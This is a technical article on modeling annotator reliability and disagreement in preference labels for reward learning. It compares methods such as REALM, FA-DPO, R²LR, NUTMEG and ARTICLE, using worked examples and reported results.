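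Another problem is that an annotator's score measures agreement with the fitted model, which may itself be inaccurate. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. It trains language models on classification questions instead of comparisons, and treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. It learns each annotator's share of non-random answers, or expertise, along with the model.

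For annotators who were right 90% of the time, REALM estimated expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99 on questions with three to five possible answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two possible answers per question, it estimated one such annotator's expertise at only 0.28. The correct value under REALM's formula would be 0.8, because lucky guesses account for part of the 90%.

The model's own mistakes may explain much of the gap. A mid-sized model trained with REALM answered 65.7% of the PIQA test questions correctly. If its errors were independent of the annotator's, the two would agree on about 63% of questions. With a fully confident model, that rate of agreement would give the annotator an estimated expertise of about 0.25. Comparisons, like PIQA questions, have two possible answers, so the same problem can affect reward learning. REALM still ranked the annotators correctly,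 and Ghiasvand and colleagues advise against treating its scores as accuracies.

Poor estimates of annotators' accuracy can still improve training if they rank the annotators in roughly the right order. The test of REALM on real labels used the crowdworkers who agreed most and least with trusted answers. On a task about personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, with one label per comment, the model's accuracy was 92.4% with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for running Dawid–Skene first and training on the result.

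Selecting the best and worst workers favors a method that tells them apart. On a dataset labeled by trained annotators of similar quality, REALM's scores ranged from 0.2 points below to 0.4 points above those of the best alternative. This result and BBQ's results for screened annotators suggest that joint estimation is worth trying mainly when annotators differ widely in quality.

### How a shared bias confirms itself

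The most serious failure happens when the reward model learns a bias from most annotators and then uses it to judge the rest. In the earlier example, Dan and Eve always choose the longer response, which is better in 60% of comparisons, while Fay is right 90% of the time and so chooses the longer one in 58%. This time, each labels a different set of comparisons.

Suppose the reward model has learned to give the longer response a 90% chance in every comparison, and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9. After one full update, Dan and Eve rise to 0.99 and Fay falls to 0.78. A second update lowers Fay to 0.68. If the reward model doesn't change, Fay eventually settles at 0.60, and Dan and Eve reach 1.00.

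Fay's lower reliability score then makes the bias toward longer responses harder to correct. When she correctly picks a shorter response, her label initially pulls the margin toward that response with a force of 0.40, but this drops to 0.04 once her score has fallen to 0.60. Dan's and Eve's labels still count almost fully, so the bias grows and Fay's score falls further.

More labels from the same people would not solve this. In EM's solution, the longer response is always better, Dan and Eve are always right, and Fay is right 58% of the time. Under the flip model, this wrong solution makes the recorded choices more probable than the true explanation does, so a more powerful optimizer would find it too.

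In simulations by Luo and colleagues, per-comparison corrections helped little with errors of this kind. The researchers tied label flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, so the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn. The angle between the estimated and true reward weights was 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, the best method they tried, compared with 0.153 with clean labels.

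### Starting points and trusted labels

Gold questions can remove the circularity if the company uses them to set the reliabilities and then holds those values fixed. Suppose the gold questions give reliabilities of 0.60 for Dan and Eve and 0.90 for Fay. On comparisons where the shorter response is better, the fitted probability that the longer one is preferred is 31%, so the ranking is correct. If all three reliabilities are fixed at 0.90 instead, that probability is 75%. As before, the gold questions must include enough cases where the shorter response is better.

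Simply adding gold answers to the running average is much weaker. If Fay gets 45 of 50 gold questions right, but the model's average confidence in her 1,000 other labels is 0.60, her combined score is $(45+600)/1050 = 0.61$. The gold answers were supposed to check the model's confidence, but they barely change the score because the other labels outnumber them 20 to 1. A company that wants to keep updating the scores should give each gold answer much more weight than an ordinary label, or limit how far a score can move from its gold-question result.

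The starting model also affects the reliability estimates. *RE-PO* warns that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, and its experiments began with models that already followed instructions well. With DPO, a good starting model offers less protection than it might seem to. The frozen reference model is usually a copy of the starting model, so every margin starts at zero however good that model is. The first predictions are then learned from the labels, and they pick up the majority's bias before any annotator's reliability estimate has been lowered.

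RW-DPO's guarantees similarly assume that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues note that this holds when label flips are unrelated to the features of the responses and the data are suitably balanced, but that even a minority of flips can make the assumption fail if they depend on those features. It is safer to train the first reward model on a small set of trusted comparisons and use its predictions to estimate each annotator's reliability before adding the other labels.

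The speed of the reliability updates can determine whether the model learns to agree with the accurate annotators or the inaccurate ones. In one of REALM's PIQA simulations, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time, so only 37% of all the labels were correct. Each question had two possible answers, so the two inaccurate annotators usually gave the same wrong one. When expertise scores changed slowly, the trained model got 40.9% of test questions right, worse than guessing. When they changed 50 times as fast, it got 65.7%, close to the 67.7% from training on correct labels.

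Pretraining had probably taught the model enough about everyday objects for its predictions to agree with the accurate annotator at first. When reliability estimates updated slowly, the model learned the wrong answers before the estimates fell for the annotators who gave them. RE-PO also did poorly at its slowest update speeds, but it did poorly at its fastest too. Fast updates help only if the model's early predictions are better than the labels, which is less likely for subtle questions of quality than for facts learned in pretraining.

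A company can check for this problem by training several times from different starting points, for example once with equal reliabilities and once with a reward model trained on trusted comparisons. If an annotator is rated reliable in one run and unreliable in another, the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the annotator is right. An expert should then review some of the comparisons where that annotator and the model disagree.

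## When reliability depends on the question

Most of the methods so far give each annotator one reliability score. An annotator named Hana, for example, might be right on 95% of comparisons about cooking and 55% about tax law. If she judges equal numbers of each, her overall accuracy is 75%, which is too low for cooking and too high for tax law. The score also depends on which comparisons she is assigned. If 90% of them were about tax law, it would fall to 59% without any change in her judgment.

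Training annotators doesn't remove this variation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate comparisons for reward models, reports that even trained annotators struggled to choose when a pair was ambiguous or depended on context, and that some pairs required outside knowledge.

Suppose Ivo, an accountant, is right on 90% of tax comparisons and 60% of cooking comparisons. His overall accuracy is also 75%, so a single score gives him and Hana equal weight on both topics. If their errors are independent, Ivo is right in 88% of their disagreements about tax, but equal weights make each one a tie.

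The best loss weights for responses of nearly equal quality are proportional to $2a-1$, so Hana's should be 0.90 on cooking and 0.10 on tax. Using her average accuracy would give her 0.50 on both, five times the right weight on tax. If Hana and Ivo each label 100 tax comparisons, their labels are worth 65 error-free comparisons with the right weights and 40.5 with equal weights. Dropping Hana's tax labels would give 64.

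Using an average $\eta$ causes larger errors in the flip model. Suppose Hana's $\eta$ is 0.95 on cooking and 0.55 on tax, and take one pair of responses on each subject for which an error-free annotator would choose response A 90% of the time. Hana chooses A in 86% of the cooking comparisons and 54% of the tax comparisons. If the model uses the average, $\eta = 0.75$, for both subjects, it can't predict a share above 75%, so training increases the cooking margin without limit. The fitted tax margin is 0.32, but the true margin is 2.20.

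### A score for each topic

The simplest remedy is to test annotators on each topic separately. If annotator $k$ gets $m_{kt}$ of $n_{kt}$ gold questions right on topic $t$, the company can use a Beta prior as before, but center it on the annotator's overall score $\hat a_k$ instead of the group average:

$$\hat a_{kt} = \frac{s\,\hat a_k + m_{kt}}{s + n_{kt}}$$

The constant $s$ is the number of questions that the overall score counts for. With $s = 20$, if Hana gets 19 out of 20 cooking questions and 11 out of 20 tax questions right, her scores are 0.85 and 0.65. After 100 questions on each topic, with 95 and 55 right, her scores are 0.92 and 0.58.

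Raw topic scores can suggest specialties that don't exist. Suppose an annotator's true accuracy is 75% on all ten topics, and the company asks ten gold questions on each. The best and worst raw scores will differ by 41 percentage points on average. Including the overall score with $s = 20$ reduces the gap to 14 points.

With twenty gold questions on each of ten topics, each annotator must answer 200, so this method suits a stable workforce and a few broad topics. But a reliability score for a broad topic can mislead, because someone who knows sales tax may know nothing about inheritance tax. A company without gold questions can run Dawid–Skene within each topic, but only where at least three annotators have labeled enough of the same items.

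### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought this idea into reward learning from human comparisons. They replaced the annotator's constant scale parameter with a function of the pair:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } y_w) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_k(x,y_w,y_l)\,\Delta\bigr)$$

An annotator's reliability is high for pairs they understand and low for others. A learning algorithm receives only the annotators' choices, so it has to infer who is reliable on which pairs.

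To measure how much this knowledge helps, they trained simulated robots with PEBBLE, the method that RIME builds on. Four simulated teachers compared clips of behavior, and each teacher's expertise decreased with distance from its specialty. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| Who judges each pair | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
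| The most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The most expert teacher, with better-chosen pairs | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The gain in walking is much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain in balancing could be chance. Both gains are the most a company could hope for, because the algorithm was given each teacher's true expertise on every pair, which the paper acknowledges isn't feasible with people.

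The last row covers pairs that no teacher could judge well because the two clips came from different specialties. Choosing only pairs of similar clips avoided this problem but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the reward model learned little from such pairs. The rule that did better also favored pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses which annotator should answer each comparison. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. Before each comparison, it calculates how much error that distribution would have, on average, after an answer from each annotator. It then selects the annotator whose answer would leave the least error on average.

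The most reliable annotator isn't always the best choice. If A is slightly better than B, a perfect judge always picks A, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. A judge who sometimes confuses similar items picks B more often when the gap is small, so the error rate reveals the gap's size. In the scale model, the information that one choice carries about the margin is:

$$I = \beta_k^2\,\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta_k\Delta)$$

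| Margin | $\beta_k = 1$ | $\beta_k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

The sharper annotator is about seven times as informative on the close pair, but the less sharp one is about twenty times as informative on the clear pair.

Barnett and colleagues tested the algorithm on made-up restaurants with three features, using 21 simulated annotators whose scale parameters ran from 0 to 4. Over 100 comparisons, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator or choosing one at random. It started with reliable annotators, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

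This advantage requires errors that become rarer as the margin grows. An annotator who flips answers at a constant rate only removes information. The algorithm also needs to know each annotator's scale parameter in advance and assumes it is the same for every question. Barnett and colleagues leave relaxing that assumption to future work. A company with rough topic scores can more safely send tax questions to Ivo, but it should still send a few to Hana so that it can find out if she learns tax law.

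### Predicting errors from the pair

A company can also predict errors from measurable features of each pair, such as its length. If $h_i$ lists the features of pair $i$, a logistic model gives the probability that annotator $k$'s label is flipped:

$$\varepsilon_{ki} = \sigma(\omega^\top h_i + b_k)$$

All annotators share the feature weights $\omega$, and $b_k$ accounts for differences in how careful they are. With six features and 100 annotators, the model has 106 parameters, compared with 1,000 if each annotator had a separate score for each of ten topics. The model is fit using errors on gold questions. A common rule of thumb is at least ten errors per feature, so six features need 60 errors, or about 400 answers to gold questions if 15% are wrong. With fewer, the model may fit chance patterns in the sample rather than real causes of error.

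An annotator's own hesitation is an easy feature to include. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time (95% interval roughly 57% to 77%). Consistency was low when they had first called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" response.

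Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, learns such a predictor during training, without gold questions or annotator identities. The predictor's inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO-implied rewards. Xu and colleagues expect people to make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read text. FA-DPO uses the predicted flip probability in the flip model's loss and alternates between training the predictor and the language model.

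These features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the predictor models difficulty more than bias. It can learn that people make more errors on long pairs, but not that they favor the longer response.

The flip model's mirror-image ambiguity is also harder to notice here, because the flip rates and margins can be reversed on only some pairs, such as the long ones, instead of the whole dataset. FA-DPO's convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that the language model already predicts true preferences correctly.

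In the main experiments, a randomly initialized logistic model assigned each pair a flip probability, and the researchers reversed the label when that probability exceeded 0.8. They then measured accuracy on unflipped test comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table gives percentages, and its fourth column shows the best result among the four competing methods other than DPO, including cDPO and rDPO.

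| Model | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 71.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly fell as the flips increased, but the test strongly favored it. The flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO fits, and the fixed cutoff meant pairs with the same features were either all flipped or all left alone. FA-DPO received only the length features, yet its predicted flip probabilities correlated at 0.935 with the real ones. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

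The first row, with no added flips, is more relevant to real data. FA-DPO's accuracy in ranking test comparisons was nearly 5 points higher than DPO's, but its responses beat the starting model's about as often as DPO's did (66.9% against 67.0%).

Like the joint methods in the previous section, FA-DPO depends on its early estimates. On another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% when the flip predictor was trained first and 77–85% without that step.

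### Learning when an AI judge is guessing

Trusted answers remove much of this ambiguity. *R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a reward model for image editing, in which a system changes a picture according to an instruction and a reference picture. An AI judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 300,000 edits from 0 to 5 on four aspects, including visual quality and consistency with the reference. People scored 20,000 of the edits.

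The judge made two kinds of error. It gave low scores to a faithful replacement of a burger, which a correction for harshness might fix. It also gave full marks to a teddy bear that clearly differed from the reference, which suggests that it was guessing. R²LR models the two separately, using the following probability that the judge gives score $m$ when the true score is $y$:

$$P(m \mid y) = \rho_i\,T_i(y,m) + (1-\rho_i)\,G(m)$$

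Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the judge's score for edit $i$ is informative, so it acts as a question-level ARM. $T_i$ is a confusion matrix like the one in Dawid–Skene, and $G$ is the distribution of guesses, which does not depend on the true score. Each aspect has its own $\rho_i$, $T_i$ and $G$. R²LR predicts $\rho_i$ from the text of the instruction and from how the judge spreads its probability over the six possible scores.

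EM fits the model. On the human-scored edits, the true score is fixed, but the algorithm still has to infer whether the judge was guessing. Suppose people gave an edit 1 and the judge gave it 5. If $\rho_i = 0.7$, $T_i(1,5) = 0.02$ and $G(5) = 0.4$, the probability that the judge's score was informative is:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = 0.10$$

This lowers the predicted reliability of edits with similar features. For each aspect, R²LR then has the judge re-score the least reliable 5% of edits, with two similar human-scored edits as examples. It drops edits whose reliability stays low and uses $T_i$ to correct the bias in the remaining scores.

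The reliability estimates did identify bad scores. The researchers compared the judge's original scores with human ones on 1,902 edits held out of training. The judge was off by an average of 1.78 points on the 100 edits with the lowest $\rho_i$ for each aspect, compared with 0.64 on the 100 with the highest.

Correcting the bias nevertheless contributed more to the reward model than acting on reliability. The researchers tested the reward model on 1,000 pairs of edits, measuring how often it put the two in the same order as people did when the human scores differed:

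| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original AI scores | 71.6% |
| Bias correction only | 75.6% |
| Bias correction and filtering | 76.3% |
| Bias correction, re-scoring and filtering | 77.2% |

The last two steps added 0.7 and 0.9 points, which could be chance in a test of this size. They appeared more useful when the researchers trained an image editor with each reward model, although AI and human ratings differed on which step helped. An AI judge's average score for edits by the model Qwen-Image rose by 0.39 points out of 5 with filtering and 0.04 with re-scoring. Ratings from twenty people, who each judged ten cases, rose by 0.10 with filtering and 0.78 with re-scoring.

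The 20,000 human-scored edits cost about $2,000–3,000 and took 40–50 working days of annotation. Huang and colleagues warn that the coverage of these edits limits the method, so unusual edits may still receive bad corrections. The correction also depends on the instruction but not on the edited image, so it will miss biases toward particular kinds of output.

### Modeling what the annotator believes

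Errors can also come from a false belief about what the AI system did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rewarded the wrong behavior. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the feedback as applying to what the evaluator believed had happened. This resembles the 2024 proposal to account for annotators' knowledge, but the question here is which facts an annotator got wrong.

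Suppose people value outputs by adding up features. For output $y$, let $f_j(y)$ be the actual strength of feature $j$, $b_j(y)$ the strength the annotator believes it has, and $v_j$ the value the annotator places on it. Then:

$$\text{rating}(y) = \sum_j b_j(y)\,v_j \qquad\qquad \text{true value}(y) = \sum_j f_j(y)\,v_j$$

Standard reward learning treats $b$ and $f$ as the same. One of Lang and Forré's examples, with illustrative values added, shows what can go wrong. A reviewer rates four programs and values a security vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3. The table shows the strengths the reviewer perceives.

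| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Program 4 has a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. Standard learning uses both the vulnerability and the rating of 3, and assigns vulnerabilities a value of 0. Under a correct model of the reviewer's beliefs, the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities, so any value fits, including a positive one.

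A fifth program has the same features as program 4, including the vulnerability, but this time the reviewer notices it and gives a rating of −2. The belief model recovers the vulnerability's true value of −5. Standard learning has to fit ratings of 3 and −2 to programs with the same features, and the best fit values the vulnerability at −2.5.

Lang and Forré prove exactly how much remains unknown in general. Let $B$ be the table of believed features for the rated outputs, $F$ the table of actual features for all possible outputs, and $V$ the set of values the company considers possible. The ambiguity in the true values of outputs is:

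$$\{F d : B d = 0,\ d \in V\}$$

Here $d$ is a change in the annotator's values that would leave every rating the same, and $Fd$ is its effect on the outputs' true values. The ambiguity disappears when no such change has any effect. This holds if each possible output's actual features are a weighted sum of the believed features of rated outputs. Annotators can therefore often miss a harmful feature without creating this ambiguity, as long as they sometimes notice it.

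Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity by shrinking $V$. In another example, a child rates stories with four relevant features, and four suitable stories are enough to recover the child's values. Knowing in advance that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree reduces the number of stories needed to three.

The data requirement is hard to meet, because the company has to know what the annotator believed about every rated output. With a flexible belief model, the company can also dismiss any inconvenient rating as a misunderstanding. If the reviewer had noticed the vulnerability in program 4 and didn't mind it, treating the rating as a mistake would discard a real preference. The guarantees are also weaker for comparisons than for numerical ratings.

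Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of ratings and true values that the exact model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the broader model from a capable AI model's internal activations. One copy of the AI model would represent what an output is actually like, and another would represent what the annotator believes about it. The second copy might be the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. The developer would train a linear layer on the second copy to predict the ratings, then apply that layer to the first copy to score outputs.

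The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it is unclear whether such a prompt would change the activations in the right way. The idea is simplest when annotators are mistaken only because they can't see something, for example when they read an AI agent's final report but not the commands it ran. The developer can then train the reward model on the reports alone and show it the commands only when it scores new work. That way, annotators' approval of a report doesn't teach the model that a harmful command behind it is acceptable. Some annotators must still see or read about harmful commands, or the labels won't reflect how much annotators object to them.

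## Telling error from real differences in preference

A reliability score based on agreement counts every departure from the consensus as an error. Some departures reflect sincere preferences, and weighting annotators by the score then reduces the influence of the people who hold them.

### A minority that looks random

Suppose all annotators agree on half of the questions, and on the other half 80% hold one view and 20% hold the opposite view. A careful annotator in the minority matches the consensus only on the questions where everyone agrees, and so scores 50%, the same as someone who clicks at random.

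Errors don't change this 50% agreement rate. If everyone reports the opposite of their preference 10% of the time, a minority member matches the consensus on 90% of the agreed questions and 10% of the divided ones, which still averages 50%.

In the flip model, an annotator with $\eta_k = 0.5$ contributes no gradient, so the minority loses all influence, even on the agreed questions, where its labels are as good as anyone's. On the divided questions, error-free labels from all annotators would give the majority's response an 80% share and a margin of 1.39. Without the minority, that share rises to 100%, and training widens the margin without limit.

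If the majority and minority views differ on 70% of the questions, a minority annotator who makes no errors scores 30%. The flip model then treats each of that person's labels as evidence for the opposite answer, even on questions where everyone agrees.

Some methods discount minority labels on purpose. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which adapts DPO to image generators, aims to reduce the harm from minority labels and rely more on majority ones. *CleanRM* (2026) treats label noise as varying between comparisons. One of its examples is the variable feedback people give when one response is more practical and the other more empathetic, although the paper says both can be reasonable.

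### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined pairs on which annotators chose different winners, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each of the paper's ten causes played a part:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
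| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. One side is most likely to be wrong in the errors category, for example because an annotator missed a false statement. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, so an annotator who picks the longer response without reading either would look like one who prefers detail. The table may therefore overstate how much disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

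Standard reward models favor one response almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

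A small gap between two responses' reward scores is a poor sign that annotators disagree about them. One study measured how often a model rated a pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing would score 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

The paper's alternative predicts an average and a spread for each response's reward. Suppose two responses have the same average and their rewards vary independently. If each has a spread of 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If each has a spread of 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call it a tie, while 24% will strongly prefer the first response and another 24% the second. A Bradley–Terry model would give the pair a margin of 0 in both cases.

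This method scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a related one reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance but too low to determine whether annotators are divided on any particular pair. The new method provided this extra information while predicting annotators' choices about as well as standard models.

Replacing human annotators with an AI judge also hides disagreement between people. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

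### Whose judgments a filter removes

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for its 2022 work on RLHF mainly by how well they agreed with the developers. Three-quarters of the contractors were under 35, and 90% had a degree.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested annotator filters on two datasets where earlier quality checks had identified spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. The filters ranked annotators by their average kappa with the others, by an agreement score called CrowdTruth, or by MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person guesses.

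On the harm ratings, kappa and MACE worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was genuine. When the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, they moved the average label away from that of the genuine annotators, and they generally narrowed the range of opinion. But 5% of 123 people is six, so a filter that removes only that many leaves at least 13 of the 19 spammers.

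Most of the spammers had labeling patterns similar to those of genuine annotators. The ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest annotators. Someone who always gives the most common rating agrees with others more often than a sincere dissenter does. Shuffling the order of the responses removes this advantage for people who always click the first response, but not for those who always pick the longer one.

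These results concern opinions. Evidence on demographics is more limited, partly because records are missing. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found social and demographic information about crowdworkers for only eight of the datasets it reviewed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that cleaning data after annotation can erase groups, but its figures on LGBTQ+ people and older women come from automatic filters on training data, not from annotator scores.

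Demographics barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, but even a small effect could matter when filtering out inconsistent annotators. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model, women's inconsistency ratio was 0.044 higher than other annotators', with a standard error of 0.024, so the true difference may be zero. But 0.044 is about half a standard deviation, because annotators differed little overall. If the difference is real and women are half of the group, removing annotators above the median ratio would keep about 40% of the women and 60% of everyone else.

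Projects that set out to collect diverse views also remove many people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) excluded about 25% of its recruits through attention checks, minimum time requirements and later quality checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. Such checks don't penalize dissent directly, but a company should compare the people it removed with those it kept.

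Some warning signs can reflect either carelessness or a sincere view. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, which would catch a tolerant person as well as a careless one. Reviewers then looked at each flagged annotator, including how long that person spent on each item.

### Three tests that separate dissent from carelessness

The following table shows three tests applied to the earlier example, with a 10% error rate for careful annotators. The longer response is assumed to be the consensus choice in half of the comparisons and the right answer to half of the gold questions.

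| Measure | Majority member | Minority member | Random clicker | Always picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the consensus | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same answer when asked again | 82% | 82% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on factual gold questions | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with others of the same kind | 82% | 82% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating questions distinguishes annotators with minority preferences from those who click at random. If a company asks 18 questions twice and requires at least 13 matching answers, it will pass 5% of random clickers and fail 9% of careful annotators. This test can't detect a consistent bias.

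Factual gold questions catch both annotators who click at random and those who choose responses by length. They must exclude questions on which careful people differ, because grading those by the majority's view would pull the minority's scores toward 50%. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) screened candidates with 50 questions about toxic comments, leaving out ambiguous ones about the identity groups in the study to avoid imposing a correct answer. Candidates needed 75% to pass.

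Factual questions also favor some groups of annotators over others. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), accuracy on reading-comprehension questions varied with annotators' backgrounds in ways that mirrored inequalities in education. A hard reading test could therefore exclude people whose preferences are clear. The official answers also need checking, since in 8 of 50 cases the researchers examined, the crowdworkers were right and the official answer was wrong.

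**Clustering before scoring** means grouping annotators by background or by how they label, then scoring each person against their own group. It works because minority members agree with one another, while annotators who click at random don't agree with anyone. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset of labeled tweets in which overall agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25), but many demographic groups had high internal agreement and differed significantly from the majority.

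Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model that separates annotator error from real differences between known groups. In the model, each question has a separate correct answer for each group, and each annotator either gives their group's answer or guesses. They simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and five labels on each of 500 questions. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of questions, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's answers, whereas NUTMEG recovered most answers for both groups. Its annotator competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

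Recovering a small group's answers takes far more labels per question. If five annotators are chosen at random for each question, a group that makes up 20% of the pool has no member on about a third of the questions. In another simulation, NUTMEG recovered 92% of a group's answers from five labels per question when the group made up 30% of the annotators. It needed more than 15 labels per question to do as well when the group made up only 10%. Deliberately assigning annotators from each group would be cheaper than adding labels from randomly chosen annotators.

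The simulations assume, as NUTMEG does, that everyone in a group shares one view. On real labels, NUTMEG improved predictions of how groups rated politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Clustering also can't show whether a group should have influence, since people who always pick the longer response form a very tight cluster. Clustering results are safest when used alongside gold questions, which have known answers.

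### ARTICLE

Testing consistency usually means asking the same question twice. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, instead test whether a language model can predict an annotator's labels from that person's other labels. The method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, has four steps:

1. Give the model ten comments that the annotator labeled as offensive or not.
2. Have it predict the annotator's labels for their remaining comments.
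3. Calculate the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.
4. Remove the annotator if the score is below a threshold, such as 0.45.

The researchers tested ARTICLE on two datasets of online comments, with annotators who were Democrats, Republicans or independents. After filtering, they combined the remaining labels within each political group and measured how well the same language model, Mistral-7B, predicted the group's labels. For comparison, they filtered with CrowdTruth. These are the F1 scores:

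| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

This comparison favors ARTICLE because the method keeps annotators whose labels Mistral-7B predicts well, and the evaluation then measures how well Mistral-7B predicts their combined labels. The scores could rise even if the labels became no more sincere or accurate.

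There is better evidence that ARTICLE measures something real. When it used different language models to list the less consistent half of the annotators, any two lists shared at least 75% of their names, compared with 50% for random lists. These lists overlapped much less with CrowdTruth's, so ARTICLE would keep many people whom an agreement filter would remove.

At a threshold of 0.45, ARTICLE kept only about 70% of annotators in one dataset and 55% in the other. It generally kept a larger share of Democrats than of any other political group, so the filter can change the political balance of the annotators. The scores may also be noisy, because annotators in the larger dataset labeled comments in sets of 20, which leaves only about ten labels to test for someone who completed one set.

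Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't reliably separate inconsistency from justified disagreement, and one of their examples suggests how it might fail. An annotator marked as offensive a comment that opposed government control of abortion but called the rioting ridiculous. The same annotator accepted one that opposed abortion bans and insulted the religious right. The researchers consider this inconsistent because both comments oppose government control. But someone who sympathized with the protesters could sincerely find only the first offensive. A language model that doesn't recognize a viewpoint will wrongly classify it as noise, and unusual viewpoints are probably the hardest to recognize.

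### Keeping the disagreement

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models so that together they reproduce the split of opinion. If reward model $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights add up to 1, the share of the set that prefers $y_1$ is:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)]$$

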